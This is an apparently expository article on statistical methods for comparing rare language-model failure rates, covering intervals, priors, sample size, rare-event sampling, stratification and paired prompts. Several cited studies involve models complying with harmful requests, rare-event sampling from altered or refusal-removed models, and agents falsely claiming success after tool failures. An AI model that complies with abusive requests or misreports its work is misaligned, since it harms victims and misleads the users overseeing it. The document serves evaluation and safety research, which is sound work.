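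Bowyer and colleagues compared such intervals with the standard alternatives. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 datasets at each rate for each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), giving 80,000 datasets per experiment. They calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, counted how often each contained the true rate, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

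For a single rate, textbook 95% intervals covered the true value too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data (here 10,000 times), also covered it too rarely. When a sample contains no failures, every resample contains none either, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the textbook one. Wilson and flat-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated coverage.

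A second experiment compared two models that answered questions independently, which has the same structure as comparing two groups of prompts.

| Interval | Quantity | Result with small samples |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Difference in rates | Coverage far too low |
| Fisher-based | Odds ratio | Coverage too high, often infinitely wide |
| Bayesian, flat prior | Both | Coverage close to the stated level |

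The Fisher-based intervals were infinitely wide in 43.5% of datasets with 3 questions, 17% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100. An infinite upper limit is inconvenient but often correct, because a table with an empty cell does not rule out a very large odds ratio.

Further experiments covered paired answers, groups of related questions, and the F1 score, a measure of classifier accuracy. The Bayesian intervals again had the best coverage, although for grouped questions this required a hierarchical model, which lets the success rate vary between groups. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two rates when data are scarce.

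However, the design favours the flat prior. If the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior, a 95% credible interval must contain the true value exactly 95% of the time on average, so the main experiments could not have shown the Bayesian method failing. They also include few cases with low failure rates, because only one uniform rate in a hundred is below 1%, and both groups fall below 1% in only one of 10,000 draws.

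The researchers also tried other distributions of true rates, and the Bayesian intervals generally remained at least as good as the textbook ones. They tested fixed rates too, but the most extreme was a 95% success rate, which is a 5% failure rate. Their results are therefore strong evidence against textbook intervals for small benchmarks, but they don't support using a flat prior for failure rates below 1%.

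### What a flat prior does when failures are rare

In the running example, the flat prior does little harm. The credible interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 12, close to the usual interval, and the posterior probability that the property increases refusals is about 99.3%. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that Fisher's one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability that the property reduces refusals, under a prior deliberately unfavourable to the observed association. That probability is 0.019 here, compared with 0.007 under the flat prior.

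With fewer failures, the prior can create an association by itself. Suppose the model refuses none of the 2,000 prompts. The posterior probability that prompts with the property have the higher refusal rate is then

1,601/(401 + 1,601) = 80%.

Neither group had any refusals. The flat prior treated high refusal rates as plausible in both groups, and 1,600 responses without a refusal rule out more of those rates than 400 do.

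The problem grows as the groups become more unequal. With 40 prompts that have the property, 1,960 that do not, and no refusals in either group, the same calculation gives 98%, and the 95% credible interval for the odds ratio lies entirely above 1. If every prompt had a true refusal rate of 0.01%, the model would refuse none of the 2,000 about 82% of the time, so an evaluator using this method would report a nonexistent association in at least that share of such studies.

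A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a failure and half a success to each group instead of one of each. It reduces the false probability from 80% to 70% in the first case and from 98% to 91% in the second. But it leaves the upper limit of the odds ratio almost unrestricted, as the results for 5 refusals in 300 against none in 300 show:

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
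|---|---|---|
| Exact, from Fisher's test | Infinite | 0.92 to infinity |
| Add 0.5, log scale | 11 | 0.6 to 203 |
| Firth, profile likelihood | 11 | 1.3 to 1,500 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 8 (median) | 1.2 to 240 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 23 (median) | 1.7 to 11,000 |

The upper limits range from about 200 to infinity because they depend more on the method than on the data. The lower limits are much closer together, and judged by any of them, the data are at best weak evidence of an association.

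A more suitable prior applies to the odds ratio itself and centres on 1, so that group sizes alone cannot create an association. One example is Sander Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia's log-F(1,1) prior, which Puhr and colleagues included in their simulations. It multiplies the likelihood by e^(β/2)/(1 + e^β) for each property but does not penalize β₀, so the average predicted failure rate matches the observed one. If the model refuses nothing, the estimated odds ratio is 1. For the running example, it is 3.7, slightly below the unadjusted 4.05. Repeating the analysis with a second prior shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior.

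### An odds ratio of 37 that depends on one response

In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) studied whether language models are more willing to excuse abuse within a relationship. They asked six models to write first-person messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking someone or sharing intimate images. The prompts varied the relationship with the victim, the type of abuse, the history of consent and how strongly the victim had resisted. This gave 320 scenarios, each with five wordings. Refusing was the correct response, and a model failed if it wrote the message, with or without a warning.

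Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 30 of 320 prompts in which the victim was a spouse or live-in partner and 1 of 320 in which she was a stranger. A logistic regression on relationship and type of abuse gave an odds ratio of 36.9 for relationship (95% interval 5.0 to 274.8). Lyu and colleagues interpret the size of this ratio as evidence that the model treats the two relationships as belonging to different "governance regimes".

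The model complied with only one prompt about a stranger, which is too few to put much weight on the size of the association. The odds ratio from the two-by-two table alone is 33.0, but it would be 16.4 with one more such compliance and infinite with none. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives 22, with an interval from 4.3 to 116. The single compliance accounts for 96% of the squared standard error, so more prompts about spouses would barely narrow the interval. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 49 and 11 prompts in the same two groups, and its odds ratio of 5.2 has a much narrower interval, from 2.7 to 10.3.

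The direction of the association is much clearer than its size. If the relationship made no difference, a split as uneven as 30 to 1 would almost never occur. The risk difference of 9.1 percentage points is also fairly precise (Newcombe interval 6.0 to 12.8), because the stranger group's rate is close to zero whether its true value is 0.1% or 1%. These intervals treat the five wordings of each scenario as independent prompts, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

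The definition of failure matters even more here than the choice of interval. Most of the 30 messages came with a warning. If only compliance without a warning counts as a failure, Claude failed on just three prompts about spouses or live-in partners and one about a stranger, which gives an odds ratio of 3.0 and an interval from 0.3 to 29.

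## How many failures a study needs, and how to collect more of them

The odds ratio of 36.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was imprecise because one group had only one failure, and extra prompts that produced no failures would barely have helped. They would barely help in the running example either, because the two refusal terms (1/6 each) make up 99% of the squared standard error of the log odds ratio. The limits of the 95% interval are the estimate divided and multiplied by 3.12. If the evaluator had sent ten times as many prompts and still seen six refusals in each group, that factor would only have fallen to 3.10.

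Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that when events are rare, the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the number of observations. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, illustrates this with three samples that all have a 2% event rate. A sample of 1,000 with 20 events is a problem, one of 10,000 with 200 may be fine, and one of 100,000 with 2,000 is safe.

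### The smallest p-value a table can give

Suppose two groups have the same number of prompts and the model fails rarely, k times in total. If the property makes no difference, each failure is equally likely to fall in either group, so the chance that all k fall in one particular group is about 1/2ᵏ. That is the most extreme split, so the smallest possible two-sided Fisher p-value is about 2/2ᵏ, which is 0.063 for five failures and 0.031 for six. A study with only five failures therefore can't reach 0.05, however many prompts the model answered.

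This minimum depends only on the table's row and column totals. *CALDERA*, a method for finding genetic variants linked to drug resistance in bacteria, uses that fact to discard comparisons that cannot reach significance without testing them. An evaluator can rule out a property in the same way once they know the total number of failures.

With unequal groups, the minimum number of failures also depends on whether the property raises or lowers the failure rate. In the running example, three refusals can be enough to show an excess among the 400 prompts with the property. Showing that the property reduces refusals takes at least 17, because with 16, there is still about a 2.8% chance that none would fall among those 400 by chance alone. A study of a rare property can therefore detect an increase in failures with far fewer failures than it needs to detect a decrease.

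### Sample size for two failure rates

These minimums assume the most lopsided split possible. An evaluator planning a study needs enough prompts to detect a realistic difference most of the time.

Let each group have n prompts, and let p̄ be the average of the two true rates. If there were no association, the difference between the observed rates would have a standard error of √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n], and a two-sided test at the 5% level would require a difference of 1.96 times that. When the true rates are p₁ and p₀, the observed difference varies around p₁ − p₀ with a standard error of √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/n}. A normal variable has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore equal 1.96 of the first standard error plus 0.84 of the second. Solving for n gives the usual formula, which appears in *Statistical primer*,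 a guide to power calculations:

n = {1.96√[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]}² / (p₁ − p₀)².

If the failure rate is 1.5% with the property and 0.375% without it, the formula gives about 1,150 prompts per group. Those 2,300 prompts would produce about 22 failures on average, 17 with the property and four or five without it. The formula assumes an approximate test. Fisher's exact test would have about 77% power with this many prompts, so an evaluator who plans to use it should add roughly 10% more prompts.

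When both rates are small, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 7.85(p₁ + p₀)/(p₁ − p₀)². Multiplying by p₁ + p₀ gives the expected number of failures in the whole study:

failures needed ≈ 7.85 × [(R + 1)/(R − 1)]²,

where R is the risk ratio. The failure rates have dropped out. If both rates fall tenfold, the study needs about the same number of failures and ten times as many prompts to find them.

| Risk ratio | Failures needed | Prompts per group, lower rate 0.375% | Prompts per group, lower rate 0.0375% |
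|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 280 | 2,840 |
| 4 | 22 | 1,150 | 11,600 |
| 2 | 71 | 6,240 | 62,800 |
| 1.5 | 196 | 20,800 | 209,000 |

A study needs more prompts when its groups are unequal in size. If a fifth of the prompts have the property, the same reasoning gives about 600 prompts with it and 2,390 without it, or 2,990 in all. The choice of formula also matters more with unequal groups. For this design, *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* gives a total of about 2,700 with a formula based on the log odds ratio and about 4,870 with one based on the difference in rates. The larger total is for a test that estimates each group's variation separately. The comparison of tests above showed that such a test needs more prompts to detect an excess of failures in the smaller group.

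Many published test sets are too small to compare rare failure rates reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight test sets to detect a drop in a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for the 250 safe prompts in *XSTEST* to 59.3% for a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts per model with a two-sided test. The failure rates are assumed, and *XSTEST* measures mistaken refusals instead of harmful answers, so these figures reflect sample size, not the quality of the test sets.

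### What a null result allows an evaluator to say

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,150 prompts with the property and 1,150 without it, and sees three failures in the first group and two in the second. The difference is far from significant. When failures are rare and the groups are equal in size, a risk ratio of R means that a share R/(R + 1) of the failures is expected to have the property. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for three out of five is 14.7% to 94.7%, so the risk ratio could be anywhere from 0.17 to 18, and the evaluator can't conclude that the property is harmless.

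The study estimates the absolute difference much more precisely than the risk ratio. Newcombe's interval runs from −0.40 to 0.61 percentage points, so the property is unlikely to cause more than about six extra failures per 1,000 prompts. If the study had produced 22 failures, split evenly between the two groups, the interval for the risk ratio would be 0.39 to 2.5, which excludes a fourfold increase.

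A study that finds no failures gives stronger evidence against a high failure rate than against a low one. Kaur compares how likely such a result is under two possible rates. Zero failures on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is good evidence against the 1% rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it gives almost no evidence against the 0.1% rate.

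### Labelling the property on fewer prompts

When labeling prompts for the property takes the most effort, the case-control design described earlier saves most of the work. If the evaluator in the running example keeps all twelve refusals and labels a random 200 of the answered prompts, about 40 of those 200 will have the property and 160 will not, which gives an odds ratio of 4.0. Depending on which 200 prompts are drawn, the estimate would typically fall between about 3.4 and 4.9.

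The 95% interval around 4.0 is 1.2 to 13, compared with 1.3 to 12.6 for the full table, so labelling fewer prompts has barely widened the interval. The evaluator can also recover the refusal rates because they know they sampled about a tenth of the answered prompts. Scaling the 40 and 160 answered prompts back up gives refusal rates of about 1.5% and 0.38%.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend this design to political scientists who study war. Their data had 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in one year, and in 1,042 of them the pair was at war. They estimate that researchers who keep every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs could save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection, or spend the money on measuring each case better.

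How many answered prompts to label depends on the cost. If there is no association, labeling m answered prompts per failure gives m/(m + 1) of the precision that an unlimited number would, so four give 80% and five give 83%. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* describes five as only 4% more efficient than four, but notes that larger numbers help when fewer than a tenth of the comparison group has the feature. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023) find in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* that larger numbers also help when the significance threshold is very strict, as in studies that test thousands of associations.

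In the running example, labelling four answered prompts per refusal would mean labelling 48, which gives 72% of the full table's precision. Labelling 200 gives 92%. Copying the refusals to balance the two outcomes adds no information, and Wang shows that it can make the estimates less precise.

The chance of selection may depend on the outcome, but it must not also depend on the property. This mistake is easy to make. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes liver cancer patients from a hospital and healthy people from the general population. The patients are also people who seek medical care, so anything linked to seeking care will seem linked to cancer. An evaluator who collects refusals from user complaints and answered prompts from ordinary logs would make the same mistake, since some groups of users complain more than others.

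### Estimating each prompt's failure probability

Sampling by outcome saves labelling but doesn't produce more failures. An evaluator can collect more by running each prompt repeatedly. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability. The share of failures over many runs estimates this probability, while a single run shows only whether the model failed that time. A group's failure rate is the average of its prompts' probabilities, and the evaluator can compare the two groups' rates using the same risk difference or risk ratio as before.

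Fisher's test no longer applies, because each prompt now has a failure rate instead of a yes-or-no outcome. The evaluator can instead shuffle the property labels among the prompts many times and record how often the shuffled difference in average failure rates is at least as large as the real one. The extra runs help more when failures are spread across many prompts than when they are concentrated in a few. If all 400 prompts with the property had a 1.5% failure probability, ten runs of each would give about 60 failures instead of six. If the model always refused the same six prompts, ten runs would also give 60 failures, but the repeats would add no information about other prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on mathematics problems concentrate on a small subset of inputs, so 60 failures from repeated runs are usually less informative than 60 from separate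 prompts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ran 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each on five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Many prompts that look safe therefore have a small chance of failing. The share of prompts that fail at least once grows with the number of runs, so a comparison based on that share requires the same number of runs per prompt in both groups.

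#### Sampling from an altered model

Running every prompt 10,000 times is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample k responses from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x)/P_altered(x).

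Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 if not. For example, a harmful response that is 1,000 times less likely under the original model counts as a thousandth of a failure. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The estimates are unbiased, so the difference between two groups' averages is too. In a small sample, though, the method can miss whole kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces. Angell and colleagues tune one altered model on a tenth of the requests and use it for all of them. If that model reproduces the original model's failures well in English but poorly in Somali, most estimates for Somali will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high. Somali prompts may then look safer than they are.

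Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model. Their method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies responses in the groups that seem likelier to fail and drops some of the others, while keeping each group's total weight constant. If it replaces one unfinished response of weight 0.01 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the responses that fail. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the method groups the responses. A poor grouping for Somali prompts would therefore make their estimates noisier, but not wrong on average.

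#### Extrapolating from an altered model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate from an altered model where failures are common. They use Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with its tendency to refuse removed. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score. Pernice and Aranguri mix the two models' scores in proportion α to 1 − α, so α = 1 is the original model and α = 0 the altered one. The method has three steps:

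1. Starting at α = 0.95, lower α in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until the mixed model complies with the harmful request at least half of the time.
2. Raise α again, with 13 to 100 runs at each step, until the model never complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

If the mixed model complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the line would predict 0.1% for the original model.

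The method was tested on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The task was to take the requests with no compliance in 100 runs and separate those with at least one compliance in 100,000 runs from those with none. The method did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and better than importance sampling. The test covers one small model and measures how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurate its probabilities are.

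Comparing groups depends more on estimating failure probabilities accurately than on ranking prompts correctly. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line but have no theory that guarantees it. If the true curve bends downwards near α = 1 for prompts without the property, and the method overestimates their failure probability threefold, a real threefold association would disappear from the estimates. The risk ratio is still correct if the estimates are off by the same factor in both groups. An evaluator can check the estimates by running a random sample of prompts from each group many times on the original model.

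#### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the highest failure probabilities in a much larger set of prompts than the one they tested. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They find that −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 5.2, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a failure probability above about 0.56%. In practice, they fit the power law to the ten highest failure probabilities in the test set.

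They tested this on prompts that asked how to make one of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities.

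A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where failures were scarce. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

These forecasts can differ between two groups with the same average failure rate, because one group may contain a few prompts that almost always fail. The evaluator has to forecast both groups at the same n, because a larger group tends to have a higher maximum even if the property makes no difference. In the running example, the ten highest probabilities would be the top 2.5% of the prompts with the property but the top 0.6% of the rest.

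Comparing two such fits is risky when each relies on a few extreme values. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) compared the toxicity of one model's responses with and without noise added to its inputs. Zhou used a related method that measures how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. With 2,000 prompts and therefore 100 extreme scores per condition, this measure differed by 0.28, well above the 0.10 that Zhou had set as the smallest difference of interest. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The smaller study had passed a standard check of how well the curves fitted the data.

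### Choosing which prompts to run again

An evaluator who can't run every prompt many times may want to focus on those most likely to fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test set, five times each on two models. They then trained a classifier to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, and used it to rank the prompts that had not failed. To check the ranking, they ran every prompt another 150 times.

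| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per response, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate per response, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed in 150 runs | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share among the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |

The top-ranked tenth contained 2.54 times as many failing prompts as a random tenth for Qwen and 1.87 times as many for Gemma. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen (2.40 times). The ranking is useful for finding prompts that fail, but five runs of every prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate on this test set, since the extra runs barely changed it.

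Broadwater and Broadwater warn that failure rates among the selected prompts are not estimates for the whole set. Comparing groups adds another problem, because a ranking based on a prompt's wording will often be related to the property. Suppose 400 prompts have the property and 1,600 don't, but the property makes no difference. In each group, 5% of prompts fail on 2% of runs and the rest never fail. The evaluator picks 100 prompts at random from each group and runs each one 150 more times. Each sample will contain about five prompts that can fail, and nearly all of them will fail at least once. As a share of the full groups, that is about five prompts in 400 and five in 1,600, a fourfold association created entirely by the choice of prompts.

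Dividing by the 100 prompts that received further runs, instead of by the size of the group, removes the bias in this case. Some bias remains if the ranking also finds risky prompts more reliably in one group. If it found ten risky prompts among those with the property and five among the rest, the risk ratio would appear to be 2.

The evaluator can prevent this by giving every prompt a known, nonzero chance of selection and weighting each result by the inverse of that chance. For example, they could rerun every high-ranked prompt and a random tenth of the others, and count each result from that tenth ten times. They should estimate the failure probabilities from the new runs only, because a prompt chosen for failing in the first five runs will on average fail at a lower rate in the next 150.

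## Confounding, stratified comparisons and paired prompts

Selecting which prompts to rerun can create a false association, and so can selecting the original prompts. If the prompts with a property also differ from the others in topic, length or difficulty, one of those differences may be the real cause of the gap in failure rates, even when a significance test correctly rules out chance. Collecting more prompts of the same kind does not fix this problem.

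Suppose the evaluator in the running example sorts the 2,000 prompts by topic.

| Topic | Refused with the property | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 6 of 300 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Other | 0 of 100 (0%) | 2 of 1,400 (0.14%) |
| All prompts | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 6 of 1,600 (0.375%) |

The model refuses 2% of chemistry prompts with the property and 2% of those without it. The fourfold gap in the bottom row comes from a confounder, the topic of the prompt. Chemistry makes up 75% of the prompts with the property but only 12.5% of the others, and the model refuses chemistry prompts about 15 times as often as the rest.

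### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

The evaluator could report each topic separately, but this would spread twelve refusals over several tables. In 1959, Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way to combine the tables while comparing only prompts on the same topic. Each topic is a stratum. If stratum i has nᵢ prompts and the four counts aᵢ, bᵢ, cᵢ and dᵢ (refused and answered with the property, then refused and answered without it), the combined odds ratio is

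Σ(aᵢdᵢ/nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ/nᵢ).

| Topic | ad/n | bc/n | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 6 × 196/500 = 2.352 | 294 × 4/500 = 2.352 | 1.00 |
| Other | 0 × 1,398/1,500 = 0 | 100 × 2/1,500 = 0.133 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.352 | 2.485 | 0.95 |

The odds ratio falls from 4.05 to 0.95. The second figure is an average of the two topics' odds ratios, weighted by bᵢcᵢ/nᵢ, which gives chemistry about 95% of the weight.

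The matching test compares the number of refusals among prompts with the property to the number expected if the property made no difference within any topic. Chemistry has ten refusals, and 300 of its 500 prompts have the property, so the expected number there is 6. For the other topics it is 2 × 100/1,500, or 0.13. The expected total is 6.13, and the evaluator observed six. Each stratum's count follows the same hypergeometric distribution as in Fisher's test, and the two variances add up to 2.48. The observed count is therefore 0.08 standard deviations below the expected total, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.93.

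The usual 95% interval for the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio runs from 0.27 to 3.3, so the data are compatible with a threefold increase in the odds of refusal. A similar weighted average gives a risk difference of −0.06 percentage points, compared with an unadjusted difference of 1.125 percentage points.

Features that the property itself changes are generally poor choices for strata when estimating the property's overall effect. For example, naming a chemical may turn a prompt into a chemistry prompt. Comparing prompts within topics would then remove the part of the effect that comes from changing the topic.

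### Sparse strata

Finer strata remove more confounding but can leave some failures unused. If no prompt in a stratum fails, both of its terms are zero and it adds nothing to the sums. The same is true if all or none of its prompts have the property. Dividing the running example into 100 narrow topics would leave at most twelve that contribute to the sums, and a refusal would not contribute if every prompt on its topic had the property.

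The Mantel–Haenszel formula works well even when some strata have empty cells, because it sums across strata before dividing. Averaging the strata's separate odds ratios would fail if any stratum had an empty cell. *AgentRoom* (2026) used the formula to compare how often coding agents abandoned the work at one file when working alone and when sharing a workspace, across 12 combinations of model and task. Some combinations had no such failures, but the pooled odds ratio was still finite, at 13.7 (95% interval 3.9 to 48). The researchers added 0.5 to the cells of the empty strata only to draw intervals for those strata.

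A single odds ratio is a fair summary only if the property has a similar effect in every stratum. *AgentRoom* reports a p-value of 0.92 from a test of whether the effect varies between strata, but such tests rarely detect variation when failures are few. In the running example, the odds ratios of 1 and 0 look very different, but the second is based on only two refusals.

The p-value can also be inaccurate because it relies on an approximation. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) notes that researchers usually check the approximation with the Mantel–Fleiss criterion, which requires the expected total to be more than 5 away from both the smallest and the largest totals that the margins allow. In the running example, the expected total is 6.13 and the possible totals range from 0 to 12, so the criterion is narrowly met.

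Martín Andrés and colleagues give an example where the approximate Mantel–Haenszel test misleads. In a cancer trial with 63 patients in three strata, its one-sided p-value is 0.076, while an exact stratified version of Fisher's test gives 0.156 and the approximate test with Yates's correction gives 0.157. They also consider it a drawback that a combined test can be significant when no single stratum is. For rare failures, that is the main reason to combine strata, since each may contain only one or two failures. Their alternative test is significant only if at least one stratum is, and its exact version with fixed margins gives a p-value of 0.38 for the same trial.

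Even so, the approximate test does better than some alternatives. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* (2026) simulated trials with 100 people in four strata, two-thirds of them treated. The stratified test had a false alarm rate of 2.4% at a stated one-sided level of 2.5%, compared with 3.7% for a Wald test, which divides the estimated average effect by its standard error. When the Wald test's threshold was raised to bring its false alarm rate down to 2.5%, it had less power than the stratified test (39.5% against 41.1%). Before that adjustment, its power was 46.5%.

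### Adjusting by regression

Regression can adjust for several features at once without a separate table for every combination. In the running example, a logistic regression that gives each topic its own baseline also estimates an odds ratio of about 0.95. A linear regression with the same baselines estimates the risk difference instead, and gives exactly the −0.06 percentage points given above.

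*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used the linear version to study political refusals, with a separate baseline for each topic and each model. Among the Chinese models it tested, the predicted refusal rate was about 80% for prompts about China and 22% for prompts about another country or none. A linear model suits refusals this common, but when failure rates are close to zero, it can predict negative rates for some prompts.

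Sparse data can also cause separation, which leaves a logistic regression without finite estimates. Weidener and colleagues left one category of protein-design task out of a regression for this reason. Regression assumes that the effects of different features combine in a particular way, and a dozen failures are too few to check that assumption.

Neither stratification nor regression can adjust for a feature that nobody recorded. An evaluator who adjusts for topic may still be comparing long prompts with short ones.

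### When every condition has its own prompts

Adjustment is also impossible when the property never varies among otherwise similar prompts. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what AI agents report after a tool fails. They wrote 100 tasks with failures such as a missing attachment or a crashed program. A response counted as a false success if the model claimed to have done something the failure had prevented. Each task had one of five prompt conditions, either neutral or with one of four kinds of user pressure: an expected answer, urgency, a forced choice, or pressure to conceal the failure.

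With basic instructions, the first three models tested reported false success in 85.0% of responses to forced-choice tasks. The rate was close to zero for neutral tasks, urgent tasks and tasks with an expected answer. This difference may be due to the content of the tasks rather than the forced choice, because the 20 forced-choice tasks have different contents from the 20 neutral ones, and some of those contents may invite false claims however the user words the request.

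Zhu and colleagues spread the conditions evenly over five types of tool failure, so the type of failure is not a confounder. They could not adjust for the rest of the tasks' content, because a stratum containing a single task has only one condition and drops out of the Mantel–Haenszel sums. They therefore present the differences between conditions as descriptive and say that these differences do not isolate the effect of wording.

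Another comparison in the same study avoids the problem, because the researchers ran all 100 tasks under three sets of instructions. Across six models, the false-success rate was 22.8% with basic instructions, 9.3% with an instruction to be transparent, and 0.8% when the model had to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action). The tasks were identical, so their content cannot explain the gap. But the four-field format changed the wording, rules and layout together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

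### Paired prompts and McNemar's test

An evaluator can hold content constant by writing each prompt in two versions, one with the property and one without. Every pair then has one of four results.

| | Version without the property fails | Version without it does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Version with the property fails** | Both fail | s pairs |
| **Version with it does not fail** | t pairs | Neither fails |

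The s + t discordant pairs are those in which exactly one version fails. In pair i, suppose the version with the property fails with probability p₁ᵢ and the other version with probability p₀ᵢ. If the two runs are independent, the chance that only the first fails is p₁ᵢ(1 − p₀ᵢ), and the chance that only the second fails is p₀ᵢ(1 − p₁ᵢ). When the property makes no difference, p₁ᵢ equals p₀ᵢ, so the two chances are equal however risky the prompt's content is. Each discordant pair is then like a fair coin toss, and s follows a binomial distribution with s + t tosses. Pairs in which both versions fail, or neither does, carry no information about the direction of the difference.

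Quinn McNemar's test, published in 1947, compares s with its expected value of (s + t)/2. The standard deviation is √(s + t)/2, so

Z = (s − t)/√(s + t), and χ² = (s − t)²/(s + t).

The discordant pairs also give an odds ratio, as Fay (2020) explains in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*. Dividing the first chance above by the second gives

p₁ᵢ(1 − p₀ᵢ) / [p₀ᵢ(1 − p₁ᵢ)],

which is the odds ratio for that pair. If it is the same for every pair, it equals the odds that a discordant pair falls in the s group, and s/t estimates it.

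#### One pair per stratum

McNemar's test is the Mantel–Haenszel test with each pair as its own stratum. Every stratum has two prompts, so n = 2.

| Which version fails | a, b, c, d | ad/n | bc/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the property | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only the one without it | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The combined odds ratio is (s/2)/(t/2), or s/t. Each discordant pair adds 1/2 to the expected number of failures among prompts with the property and 1/4 to the variance. The other pairs add nothing to the variance or to the difference between observed and expected failures. The Mantel–Haenszel statistic is therefore the same as McNemar's.

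Ordinary logistic regression overstates the association if the evaluator gives every pair its own baseline. It estimates the odds ratio as (s/t)², where s and t are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction, so 12 pairs in one direction and 4 in the other give an estimate of 9. Conditional logistic regression, which analyses only the direction of the discordant pairs, gives the correct estimate of s/t, or 3.

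With N pairs, the risk difference is (s − t)/N, which equals the difference between the two overall failure rates. Its confidence interval has to account for the pairing. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that the standard formula could give limits outside the possible range and proposed better intervals. Phi is harder to interpret for paired data. Lyu and colleagues report it for 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in the victim's relationship to the writer. Phi computed from the four cells of a paired table measures how strongly the two versions tend to fail on the same scenarios, not how much that relationship matters.

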